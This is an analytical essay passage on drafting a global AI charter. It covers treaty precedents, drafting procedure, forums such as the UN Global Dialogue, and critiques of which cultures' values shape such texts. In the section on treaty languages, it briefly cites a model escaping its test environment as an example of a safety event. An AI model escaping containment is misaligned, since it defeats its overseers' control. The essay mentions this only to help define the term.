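One explanation is that no state had asked for any of these texts. Rosenboim notes that the schemes of the 1940s were vague about who would join and how the schemes would be established. Some federalists tried to bypass governments. The Harvard Crimson (1955) described a "People's World Convention" in Geneva in 1951, where there were supposed to be unofficial delegates, one for every million people. Tennessee sent two delegates, but attendance was otherwise very poor.

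But private drafting alone does not make a text fail. Five private citizens of Geneva founded what became the Red Cross in 1863. The Swiss government adopted their cause and called a conference, and the next year twelve states signed the first Geneva Convention, which protects wounded soldiers and the people who treat them. World federalists also had political support. According to the Federation of American Scientists, John F. Kennedy and more than 100 other members of Congress proposed in June 1949 to turn the UN into a world federation. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for international control of atomic energy, failed despite the American government's support.

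Baratta's history of the movement, *The Politics of World Federation*, puts more weight on the Cold War, which ended the friendship between the wartime allies while Congress was still holding hearings on world federation. The Cold War certainly removed any chance that Moscow and Washington would disarm under a common parliament, but it explains less about the years before and after it. In 1944, while the allies were still fighting together, Clark had already proposed a world congress with weighted votes and binding powers over peace and war, and the governments designing the UN chose a weaker body. The last assembly for the Earth constitution met in 1991, the year the Soviet Union broke up, and the constitution has gained no ratification in the thirty-five years since.

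The Chicago text reflects its narrow authorship. Its world government would administer territories "immature for self-government", and its declaration of duties distinguishes citizens from a "ward and pupil" of the world commonwealth. This colonial language appeared about a year after India's independence. Yet the Earth constitution, which had authors from several continents and contained nothing so condescending, was no more successful. Broader authorship may be necessary for a text that the world accepts, but these cases suggest it is far from sufficient.

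The remaining explanation is the amount of power the drafters asked for, and it fits the record best. Governments have often given up some control when they could do so in steps. In 1951 six European states put their coal and steel under a joint authority, and their successors built the European Union on it over the next four decades. The world constitutions offered no such first step. Even Clark and Sohn, whose plan was limited to peace, wanted every state to give up its army within ten years.

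All three texts were private drafts and all three would have required states to give up a great deal, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed to their failure. Still, the Clark–Sohn plan shows that a treaty covering few subjects can demand a lot, and states look at what they would lose. The United States and China might find a one-page ban on frontier training harder to accept than a long convention of principles.

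### An atomic energy agency for AI

Most current proposals for a single-purpose treaty copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert material to weapons. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested in May 2023 that work on superintelligence would probably need something similar one day.

People often confuse the IAEA's founding statute of 1957 with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The statute created the agency but did not by itself open every member's reactors to inspectors. The treaty obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, under an agreement between each state and the agency. Similarly, if a charter only founded an AI agency, that agency might have no right to enter a data centre.

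In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) copies both parts. He starts with national laws under which a company planning a training run above about 10²⁶ operations would notify its government, submit a risk assessment and later accept independent tests of the model. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. It would begin with evaluations and cooperation between national AI safety institutes, then move on to trial inspections of data centres. Finally, under a "Secure Chips Agreement", a state could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified its regulation.

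Chips play the role for AI that uranium plays in the nuclear system. Belfield notes that for many of the steps in making an advanced chip, only one to three companies worldwide can do the work, whereas each kind of sensitive nuclear equipment has six to 59 manufacturers. Because frontier training also needs very large buildings, he concludes that an agency could concentrate on the five to ten largest developers. He concedes that the case would be much weaker if companies could get the same capabilities from far less computing, or spread a training run over many sites.

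Of the three options, a single-purpose treaty requires the least agreement about values. Governments that disagree about democracy, religion and the purpose of technology can still agree to report any training run above a given size. They would have to agree that the danger is real and that it deserves an agency before other problems do. That is also a value judgement, but a much smaller one than a world constitution requires.

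Consent is harder to secure. Most states train no frontier models and would gain little from a treaty that only restricts such training, so Belfield gives his agency a second task of spreading access and benefits. The founders of the IAEA made a similar bargain when they promised help with civilian nuclear power. The chip rule would also put pressure on reluctant states to join. A government that ratifies to keep its supply of chips has legally consented, since nobody used force, but it may leave as soon as it can buy chips elsewhere.

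China would have particular reason to object. The United States and its allies and partners have most of the machines and factories used to make the most advanced chips, and Belfield builds his agreement on existing American-led export controls. He also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training in a joint project, and he leaves agreements with "adversaries" to the plan's last phase. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as American control of the technology with an international agency attached. The plan also relied on a presidential order that required developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

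An agency that only inspected data centres, and applied the same rule to American and Chinese ones, would avoid much of this difficulty. But it would also lose the leverage that Belfield wanted from chips, so both governments would join only if they feared each other's systems, or their own, more than they feared inspection.

### Principles first, duties later

A framework convention lets states join a treaty before they can agree on duties. Two environmental treaties that took this approach had very different results.

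In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna to protect the ozone layer, which screens out harmful ultraviolet light. They promised to do research, share information and take appropriate measures, but did not limit any chemical. Two months later British scientists reported that the layer was thinning severely over Antarctica every spring. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in January 1989 and required parties to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by the end of the century. The parties later turned the cut into a complete phase-out, and every UN member has ratified the protocol.

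The 1992 climate convention had much the same design, but its Kyoto Protocol did not enter into force until 2005. The United States never joined the protocol, and Canada withdrew from it. The world now emits over 60 per cent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990.

Much of the difference was economic and had little to do with drafting. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. American officials calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if few others followed. Fossil fuels, by contrast, powered almost every part of every economy, and in 1992 most of their uses had no cheap replacement.

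The Montreal Protocol on ozone also gave countries better incentives to join than Kyoto did. Its parties could not trade in the controlled chemicals with states that stayed out, so a country that refused to join risked losing its suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. Kyoto had some money for poorer countries but no comparable penalty for staying out.

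A third difference was in the climate framework itself, which listed the industrialised countries by name in a 1992 annex. Negotiators then used that list to decide who had targets under Kyoto, and China was not on it. In July 1997, before the Kyoto conference opened, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States without also binding developing countries in the same period. Under the Montreal Protocol, a developing country kept its extra time to comply only while it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. A drafter of an AI framework should probably prefer a measurable threshold of this kind. A list of "frontier AI states" written in 2027 could be out of date within a year, whereas a threshold based on a measure such as training compute would cover new developers as they appeared.

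AI resembles ozone in that only a few companies build frontier systems, and they depend on a concentrated supply of chips. It resembles climate in that these companies and their governments expect enormous profits and military advantage from more capable models, and a limit on capability would leave them no substitute. Under a testing rule, developers could still release models once they had spent some time and money testing them, just as refrigerator makers could change their coolant. So a first protocol on testing or incident reports has a fair chance of following the ozone pattern, while one that capped training would run into most of the problems of Kyoto.

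The method's main weakness is that it is slow. Going from a signed framework to a protocol in force took almost four years for ozone and almost thirteen for climate. The Council of Europe's AI convention was still not in force after two years. Frontier developers may release several generations of models in that time.

Drafters can shorten the wait by negotiating the framework and its first protocols together. The 1980 UN convention on certain conventional weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs, began with three protocols, and a state could join only if it accepted at least two of them. Fifteen years later its parties added a ban on blinding laser weapons, before armies relied on them. An AI framework could likewise require each state to accept a protocol on incident reports when it joins, but some governments that would have signed the principles alone would then stay away.

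## Choosing who writes the text

Whatever scope the drafters choose, other people will have made many of the decisions before the drafters discuss the first clause. The host will have chosen which governments to invite and how many seats each gets. The chair will have presented a single draft, and may also have decided how many objections are needed to block a change to it.

Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage that is easy to miss, because most of the draft's sentences are never debated. The Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, began as a draft that President Woodrow Wilson assembled mainly from British and American proposals. M. Florence Wilson's *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace* traces that draft through the minutes of the commission that negotiated it in early 1919. The commission left the preamble's wording almost unchanged.

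Smaller states held nine of the nineteen seats on the commission, which let them change the draft. The original gave five great powers permanent places on the League's Council and left two for all other states. The smaller states raised that number to four.

### Japan's clause in 1919

Japan was one of the five great powers and had two delegates on the commission. Its emigrants faced racial barriers in the United States and the British dominions. In February 1919 it proposed that League members should treat one another's nationals equally, whatever their race. The proposal failed, and by 11 April the Japanese delegates had dropped the mention of race and asked only for a phrase in the preamble endorsing "the principle of the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals".

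Lord Robert Cecil, for Britain, replied that the phrase was either too vague to matter or an invitation to interfere in domestic affairs. He added that Japan's permanent seat on the Council already made it an equal. President Wilson, who chaired the commission, expected the amendment to cause controversy outside it. Delegates from Italy, France, China and several smaller states supported it.

Eleven of the seventeen delegates present voted for the phrase. The president ruled that it had failed because the vote was not unanimous. (Florence Wilson records a defeat by seventeen to eleven, which is impossible in a commission of nineteen. She probably took the number present for the number against.)

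The commission had not always required unanimity. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, says the president had let several other matters pass without it. Florence Wilson found only one decision made by a bare majority, the choice of Geneva over Brussels as the League's seat. Delegates questioned that precedent at the same meeting, and the president defended it.

His ruling can be defended on the grounds that no majority could make Britain sign, and a League without the British Empire would have been badly weakened from the start. But this argument only helps states that the chair believes would refuse. Japan could have refused too. On 28 April the full conference adopted the Covenant unanimously, with Japan reserving the right to raise the question again, as the president's doctor noted (Grayson (1919), in *Cary T. Grayson Diary*). Japan was also bargaining for former German rights in the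 Chinese province of Shandong, which it won two days later, so it had something to lose by walking out.

William Hughes, the Australian prime minister, was the clause's fiercest opponent, though he had no seat on the commission. He wanted to protect his country's ban on non-white immigration, and according to KQED he pressed the rest of the British delegation until it opposed the clause. Japan had two seats and a majority, but Hughes had more influence over the outcome because he could sway a delegation with a veto.

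### Nine years on the Law of the Sea

The third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea opened in December 1973 with nearly every state taking part. It had to settle how far a state's control extends from its coast, who may sail through narrow straits, and who may mine metals from the deep seabed, which the UN General Assembly had called the common heritage of mankind.

Developing countries could have outvoted everyone else, but a law of the sea that the main naval powers rejected would have been of little use to them. So the delegates agreed not to vote on matters of substance until they had exhausted all efforts at consensus. Consensus is a looser test than unanimity because it requires only that no delegation formally objects, so a government can stay silent about an article it dislikes.

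They also treated the convention as a package, in which no article was final until all were. Coastal states would get economic zones reaching 200 nautical miles out to sea, the naval powers would keep free passage through straits, and developing countries would share the proceeds of seabed mining. To stop governments from keeping the parts they liked and dropping the rest, the drafters forbade reservations except where an article expressly allowed them.

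The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea started without a common draft, and after its first long session in 1974 it had little more than rival proposals. In 1975 its president, Hamilton Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, asked the chairmen of the three main committees to write a single negotiating text, each covering his own committee's subjects. The text was not binding, but a delegation that disliked an article now had to persuade others to change it, whereas before it could propose its own version.

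This gave the chairmen a great deal of power. In 1977 Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the seabed committee, altered articles that a negotiating group under the Norwegian minister Jens Evensen had worked out. The chief American delegate, Elliot Richardson, protested strongly. The next year the conference adopted a rule that no individual, not even its president, could revise the text alone. A revision had to come out of the negotiations or win widespread and substantial support in the full conference.

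By then two American presidents had left office during the talks, and a third would leave before they ended. In 1981 the new Reagan administration announced a review of the whole draft. It objected to the seabed articles, which would have required mining companies to sell their technology and allowed later amendments to bind the United States without its consent. In April 1982 the American delegation asked for a vote, and the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and the Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany abstained.

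The procedure was only partly to blame for the US refusal to join the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. American delegates had helped write the text and had got most of what they wanted on navigation, but the negotiation lasted nine years, long enough for elections to change the governments taking part. The United States was also able to take some of the package's benefits without accepting the rest. In 1983 President Reagan announced that it would follow the rules on navigation and coastal zones as customary law, but he left out the seabed articles. In 1994 governments rewrote the seabed rules to meet most of the American objections. Most other industrial countries then joined, and the convention now has about 170 parties, but the US Senate has never approved it.

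Belfield's plan for an AI agency relies on a similar trade, in which states accept regulation in exchange for chips. Drafters who copy it should check which benefits they can withhold from a state that does not join. They can withhold time on a shared computing centre, but probably not a testing method that anyone can download.

### Four places to write a charter

The United States and China could probably write a text fastest, if they wanted one. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Rivals have moved quickly after a scare before, as when Washington and Moscow agreed their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

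Anyone left out of the drafting would find it hard to change the basic design later. In August 1967 the American and Soviet governments presented identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Other states won additions, including a duty on the nuclear powers to negotiate about disarmament, but they did not remove the division between states that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not.

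A club of willing states is nearly as quick. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to ban anti-personnel landmines, and 122 states signed a treaty fourteen months later. The United States, Russia and China did not sign. For AI, the fastest-growing club is probably Pax Silica, an American-led group on the supply of chips and minerals. It launched in December 2025 and had 24 signatories by the end of June, according to Tanner and colleagues. They include Kazakhstan, which is also a founder of the Shanghai organisation, but not China.

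Clubs can also lose interest quickly. The G7 updated its reporting framework for AI developers in May 2026, but its leaders' texts a month later did not mention it. The leaders did have lunch with the heads of several AI companies, and they brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners, which gave those countries a useful role but no power to block the text.

The UN does not exclude any government by design. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) concede that the G7 and similar bodies can set technical standards faster, but argue that only the UN can bring together the people who regulate AI, build it and live with it. They are right about membership, but the UN's record on speed is poor. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and governments extended them to 2028 just before the Bridgetown summit, according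 to Berliner Zeitung.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance cannot write a charter either. The United Nations' *FAQ* says it "is not a negotiating forum", and each session ends with a summary by its co-chairs. The General Assembly gave it no new money from the regular budget. The UN calls it annual, but experts in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said its present mandate covers only one more session, in May 2027. Drafters who want to work through the whole UN would need a new mandate from the Assembly.

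The remaining choice is a body in which companies and citizens sit beside governments. President Kagame of Rwanda and the heads of the software company Salesforce and the International Telecommunication Union launched the AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July 2026, and it met within a week. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Tanner and colleagues mention no seats for citizens.

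The International Labour Organization, created by the peace conference of 1919, includes people from outside government in writing its conventions. Each country sends two delegates from its government, one from employers and one from workers, and all four vote separately. A convention needs two-thirds of the votes and usually takes two annual conferences to write. Governments still decide whether to ratify it. An AI charter would have difficulty finding an equivalent of the workers' delegate. Trade unions could choose delegates for workers, but people who use AI systems, or lose a job to one, have no comparable organisation in most countries.

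AI companies would be useful to any of these drafting bodies because they know things about their models that governments do not. They should probably give evidence and answer questions but not vote, since a developer voting on the threshold for testing would have an obvious interest in setting it just high enough to exempt its next model.

A mixture of bilateral and UN negotiation looks most workable. The United States and China would have to settle the terms of inspection between themselves, since nobody else can make them accept any. A UN conference could then negotiate the rest, provided the two countries brought a draft that the others could still amend, rather than a finished text they could only sign or reject.

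### Who came to Geneva

The best-known count of absent states comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body. It looked at seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none, most of those in the Global South. The count excluded UNESCO's recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions, so it measured exclusion only from initiatives outside the UN. Camelli and de Mooij still cited it in the present tense in January 2026, but it is better read as history because governments have started several new bodies since the count was made.

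According to the United Nations, the first Global Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, including six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 from more than 170 countries. The figures may differ because some organisers counted registrations and others counted attendees. By any of these counts, most of the world's governments were there.

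Guterres said that 111 of the countries had never before joined a discussion of AI. He must have meant something narrower, because all of UNESCO's members had adopted its recommendation on AI in 2021. The countries' representatives also varied in seniority. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office.

The change in attendance could still affect what a charter says. Organisations and individuals sent in 1,532 written submissions before the session. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A charter written by 163 delegations would probably start with chips and training, while one written by researchers and campaigners would probably start with testing.

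In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil-society coalitions praised the co-chairs but wrote that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little representation and that there were few chances to talk to governments directly. Their practical requests include confirmation for speakers that they are on the list, two weeks' notice when a panel changes, and help with visas, especially for people from the Global South, who may otherwise be unable to attend even when invited.

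Two Global South networks objected to the emerging AI order itself as well as to the arrangements. Their statement, the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), says this order "lacks legitimacy" because poorer countries supply labour, minerals, land and energy to an industry they do not control. The networks want publicly owned computing power for the world, and "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle in climate law that richer states should carry heavier duties. More seats at a meeting would not satisfy them if the agenda left these subjects out.

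In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, Spiniello (2026) makes a related point about the African Union. She argues that participation is now formally broad, but a few powers still control the infrastructure, the agenda and the concepts. She sees the Union's continental AI strategy as a way for African governments to agree on positions before the final stage of negotiations. This is sound advice, because a shared proposal that arrives before the first draft can become part of it instead of having to be added later as an amendment.

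### A procedure for the drafter

The first step is to define in writing what counts as agreement, before anyone proposes a clause. Otherwise, a chair could determine the result by choosing between a majority and unanimity after the votes are in.

One person or a small team has to write the first full text, because 190 delegations cannot. For example, the drafting committee of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights started from an outline by a UN official. For AI, a team with no tie to a government or company that trains frontier models would be easier to trust, though it would need technical advisers from such governments and companies. The team should work under the 1978 Law of the Sea rule, so that nobody can quietly change the text overnight.

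Delegates then put square brackets around the words they have not agreed. The sentence "Each Party [shall] [should] submit frontier models to [independent] testing [before release]" has three open choices and therefore eight possible versions, ranging from a binding duty to a recommendation. A chair normally gives such a sentence to a small group of the states that care most, and the group reports back to everyone. It helps to record which states want each bracket and why, since some governments add brackets only to have something to trade away. The group should also treat the choice between "shall" and "should" as substantive. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, American officials found a late "shall" that might have required them to seek Senate approval. A UN official read out "should" as a technical correction, and the conference adopted the agreement minutes later.

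Languages need the same attention. UN treaties are usually authentic in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, each version has equal authority unless the treaty provides otherwise. If two versions differ, a court looks for the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose. The Chinese word *anquan* and the Russian *bezopasnost* both mean "safety" as well as "security". Readers in Beijing or Moscow could therefore take a duty to ensure "AI safety" to cover state security, including control of what people may say. Making English alone authentic would avoid the conflict, but it would give English speakers the final say over the charter's meaning. It would be better to draft in at least two languages from the start and define the term by the events it covers, such as a model escaping its test environment.

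Last, the drafter has to consult people outside the room and be able to prove that their views affected the text. It is a bad sign if organisers count submissions without answering them, or hold hearings after the main bargains have been struck. The League of Nations commission heard thirteen neutral states over two days in March 1919, after it had published a draft. Cecil then pressed for larger national delegations in the League's Assembly, and the commission refused. But President Wilson, who had to satisfy critics in the US Senate, obtained a new right for members to withdraw.

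People who attended a meeting after the Geneva Dialogue had similar suspicions. Some told the Global Network Initiative that consultations had been "more monologue than dialogue" and asked how the organisers used what people sent in. The simplest answer would be a public table showing, for each proposal, either the sentence it changed or the reason it was rejected. The five coalitions had asked the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance, and to make precaution the baseline. The United Nations lists four areas of convergence from the co-chairs' summary, which include human rights and the protection of children but not bans or precaution. The summary may have left these out because governments disagreed about them, but without such a table, the coalitions cannot tell whether anyone considered their request.

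## How one civilisation's values get into a global text

A team that follows every step of that procedure can still write a charter that looks like the work of one culture, even if everyone acts in good faith. Drafters put brackets only around wording they disagree about, so the ideas they all take for granted enter the text unmarked.

### Where values enter a draft

The most obvious place for one civilisation's values to enter a treaty is the preamble. It creates no duties, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a court reads it as part of the context when interpreting the articles. In 2023 the Chinese government launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission on science and technology. One of its opening aims is "building a community with a shared future for mankind". This is President Xi's slogan for Chinese foreign policy,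 and China wrote it into its constitution in 2018, though few people would object to its literal meaning. If a state ratified a treaty with this phrase in its preamble, Chinese diplomats might cite that as support for the doctrine.

The hosts of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi were open about where their language came from. The declaration begins with a Sanskrit maxim, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) notes that the hosts named its seven pillars "Chakras". A delegate can see at once that "Chakras" is an Indian word and decide whether to object. "Autonomy" is harder to question because a European drafter may not notice that it comes from a particular tradition.

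Values also enter through the list of harms. In the preamble to their AI convention, the Council of Europe governments oppose "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance and censorship practices". In its initiative, China opposes using AI for "manipulating public opinion, spreading disinformation" and interfering in other countries' "social systems and social order". Suppose a foreign chatbot tells users where an illegal demonstration will take place. On the European list, the harm would probably be a government blocking the answer, while on the Chinese list it could be the answer itself. The two lists overlap on discrimination and the misuse of personal data.

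Some critics think the fear of AI destroying humanity is itself a cultural product. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, argues that many traditions have stories in which powerful beings arrive, live among humans and leave without ending the world. One of his examples is the Dajjal of Islamic tradition, which is an odd choice because the Dajjal is a deceiver from whom Muslims pray for protection. Concern about losing control of AI also exists outside the West. In the closing statement of the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, the chair called for measures to ensure "that AI always remains under human control" (Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026).

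Drafters also have to decide who holds the rights. Article 7 of the Council of Europe convention protects "human dignity and individual autonomy", which belong to persons. The Chinese initiative would give all countries the same right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It does mention people, but the Chinese version refers to *renlei quanyi*, the rights and interests of humanity, rather than *renquan*, the usual term for human rights. The same sentence makes *shehui anquan*, the safety of society, a condition of AI development. The official English translation of that phrase is "social security", which many readers would take to mean pensions.

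Families and communities can hold rights too. Under the 1981 African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, peoples have rights and individuals have duties to their families. First Nations in Canada apply principles of ownership, control, access and possession to data about their communities. Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning*, want a similar kind of ownership for communities whose languages AI systems use. Suppose a company wants to train a model on the genetic records of a small island people. Each patient might consent, the elders might refuse because the records also reveal things about relatives, and the health ministry might claim the data as a national resource. Whose answer counts depends on whether the treaty gives the right to "persons", "communities" or "states".

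Balancing safety against development is partly a value judgement, although it looks technical. China wants governments to "put equal emphasis on development and security", so a government could reject a safety test because the delay would slow growth or keep a useful medical system out of rural clinics. Under the Council of Europe convention, each party adjusts its measures to the "severity and probability" of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Lost growth is not one of those harms, although the preamble refers to innovation and development. Under the Chinese wording, a poor country and a rich one could apply the same test to the same model and reasonably reach different answers.

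Testing standards are the least visible way for one civilisation's values to enter a global text, and for frontier AI probably the most important. Developers shape a model's answers partly by having people compare pairs of answers and then training the model towards the ones they prefer. Some developers also write a list of principles and train the model to correct its own answers against it. Whoever chooses the people who compare answers, or writes the principles, decides what a good answer is. Similarly, if a treaty article required models to be "safe", whoever wrote the test would decide what counts as safe.

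Governments already test AI models for political content. Chinese rules of 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, tells developers to keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and sets a minimum refusal rate of 95 per cent. In July 2025, President Trump ordered American agencies to buy only language models that meet a principle of "ideological neutrality". His order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Two months later, the American government's AI testing centre reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The Chinese and American rules differ greatly in how much they restrict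 ordinary users, but officials from both countries would bring political standards for a good answer to an international testing body.

Mukherjee and Mathew are more worried about small languages. A model may translate a caste-coded insult correctly and still miss the threat, because its developers never defined that harm. They want native speakers and cultural experts to write the principles for their own languages. Their paper is an opinion piece and reports no trial of the proposal, which would also need a way to choose the experts.

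### The colonial-law critique

Words such as "responsible" and "universal" remind many people from former colonies of the nineteenth century, when international lawyers in Europe and America reserved full membership of the legal community for "civilised" states. James Lorimer, a Scottish professor, divided humanity in 1883 into civilised, barbarous and savage peoples and gave each group a different degree of legal recognition. In practice, a state counted as civilised if Europeans trusted its laws and courts with their own lives, property and trade.

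Under this "standard of civilisation", treaties of the 1850s let Western consuls try their own nationals for crimes committed in Japan. Japan then wrote new legal codes on French and German models, and the consular courts closed in 1899. British and American courts remained in China until 1943. A government could regain authority over its own territory by becoming more like the states that had taken that authority away, and those states decided when it had changed enough.

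The practice has ended, but its language remains in international law. Article 38 of the statute of the International Court of Justice still requires judges to apply "the general principles of law recognized by civilized nations". Lawyers wrote the phrase in 1920 for the court's predecessor, and governments kept it in 1945. In 2023 the UN's International Law Commission used "community of nations" instead in its draft conclusions on these principles. The old words remain in the statute because an amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

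Antony Anghie, a legal scholar born in Sri Lanka, makes the critique in its strongest form in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005). He argues that colonial encounters shaped the basic ideas of international law, including sovereignty, whereas the usual history is that European states developed the law among themselves and later extended it to everyone else. Anghie begins with Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish theologian who lectured in the 1530s on the conquest of the Americas, and whose premise that everyone belongs to one moral community became a justification for that conquest. Vitoria rejected the claim that the native peoples lacked reason or had no right to their land. But he thought that because they had reason, a universal law of nations bound them too, and that it gave Spaniards the right to travel and trade in their territory. If they resisted, they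 broke this law, and Spain could lawfully make war on them.

Anghie finds the same pattern in later periods. Lawyers describe one society's practices as universal and another's as a local departure, then design institutions to close the gap. He traces this through the territories that the League of Nations placed under European administration and modern programmes of "good governance". His work belongs to Third World Approaches to International Law, a scholarly movement that formed in the 1990s.

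A critic of this school could make a good case against some AI proposals. Under Belfield's plan, for instance, a state could import the most advanced chips only after an international agency had certified its regulation. The countries that already make or buy those chips would have the most influence over certification. An official in Lagos or Hanoi might see this as another standard of civilisation, one that judged laboratories instead of courts. The drafters' sincere wish to prevent a disaster would not matter much to the official, since Vitoria was sincere too.

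The comparison has limits, because almost any international standard separates those who meet it from those who do not, and a drafter can't tell from that pattern alone which standards are unjust. A more useful question is whether the states that set a standard must also meet it, as judged by someone they do not control. The consular powers never submitted their own courts to Japanese inspection. An AI agency that examined laboratories in California before it certified anyone else's regulation would differ from them in the most important respect. These scholars also generally don't want to abandon international law, which weak states need more than strong ones.

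### Critiques from Africa and China

Decolonial writers extend the argument from law to technology. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) describe practices that they think continue colonial relations after the end of empire. One is testing products on people with little legal protection, and they cite Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on elections in Nigeria and Kenya before its better-known work in the United States. On this view, a charter with faultless wording on rights can still protect an unjust industry if its drafters regulate finished models and ignore the labour, data and minerals that go into them.

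Another group of critics starts from Ubuntu, a family of ideas from southern Africa often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". Sabelo Mhlambi, in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), argues that Western philosophers defined a person by individual reason, that colonisers used this definition to rank whole peoples below themselves, and that AI researchers adopted the same view of intelligence. Under Ubuntu, people become fully human through their relationships, so a system can do wrong by damaging those relationships even if no individual has a complaint. For example, an automated lender might treat each applicant fairly and lawfully but destroy the savings club neighbours used to help one another. A drafter who accepted this argument would require developers to assess effects on communities as well as on users.

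Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, makes a version of this objection in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025). Drafters often choose human rights as their foundation because the rights are supposed to be universal, but a culture that puts the community first may not consider individual rights most important. He contrasts individual privacy in Europe with collective harmony in East Asia. That contrast is too simple, since Japan and South Korea have had data-protection laws for years and China passed its own in 2021. He is more convincing about "dignity". He cites work by Rueda and colleagues showing that people have used the concept both to defend care robots for the elderly and to oppose them. Because both sides can accept the word, it can help a conference reach agreement, but it won't help a regulator decide between them.

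Chinese critics focus on who controls the rules. In a 2024 speech, Ma Xinmin, the legal adviser of China's foreign ministry, described four contests in AI governance, including one over who leads it, one over regulatory ideas, and one between development, national security and human rights. Geopolitechs' *Legal adviser of China's foreign ministry* translates his word *zheng* as "battle", although the milder "dispute" is equally possible. Ma also said that international human-rights law has an important guiding role.

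*世界AI大會．二｜西方敘事下 南南合作是全球南方訴求實現機制* (2026), which appeared in HK01 and in a Chinese journal early that year, argues that Western governments present particular standards, mostly about privacy and transparency, as universal, and treat the Global South as a pupil that has yet to learn them. Legislators then make the standards conditions for entering a market. Under the EU's AI Act, a small firm in a poor country has to meet the same requirements for a high-risk system as a large American one, but can less easily afford the lawyers. The author accepts that human-rights language protects vulnerable groups and makes it easier to hold companies to account, and calls the values "reasonable", but says they do not match what poorer countries need most, which is better public services and control over their own data. The proposed remedies include exemptions or grace periods for development.

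This is a serious argument about costs, and a drafter could accept most of it without giving up any human right. It is weaker as an argument about where the values came from. The author counts UNESCO's recommendation among the texts that spread Western ethics, although every UNESCO member, including China, adopted it. Some governments may have adopted it because refusing would have looked bad, but that would need evidence.

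### Who speaks for a culture

At the Shanghai conference in July, the chair called for respect for differences in "social systems and forms of civilization". Respect for "the diversity of civilizations" is also one of the principles of the Chinese-led AI organisation. Several Asian governments made similar appeals to culture in the "Asian values" dispute of the 1990s. But a government usually decides what its civilisation's values are, and it may leave out the views of many of its own citizens. In December 2008, 303 Chinese writers, lawyers and others published *Charter 08*, which called freedom, equality and human rights the common values of humankind. A Chinese court sentenced one of them, Liu Xiaobo, to eleven years in prison.

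China's critics think the same thing is happening with AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* finds no commitment to freedom of expression or access to information in the framework China promotes abroad. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for an Australian security think tank, treats AI safety in China as a form of political control and tests how Chinese models censor sensitive images. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that China, like any leading power, wants international rules to reflect its own values and institutions. If so, removing Western terms from a charter would not make it neutral, because other governments would propose their own.

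Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models have censorship built in, but that Russian and Chinese propagandists have also used ChatGPT, an American product, to tailor their messages. A right to information would give citizens grounds to challenge either kind of manipulation, whoever had made the model.

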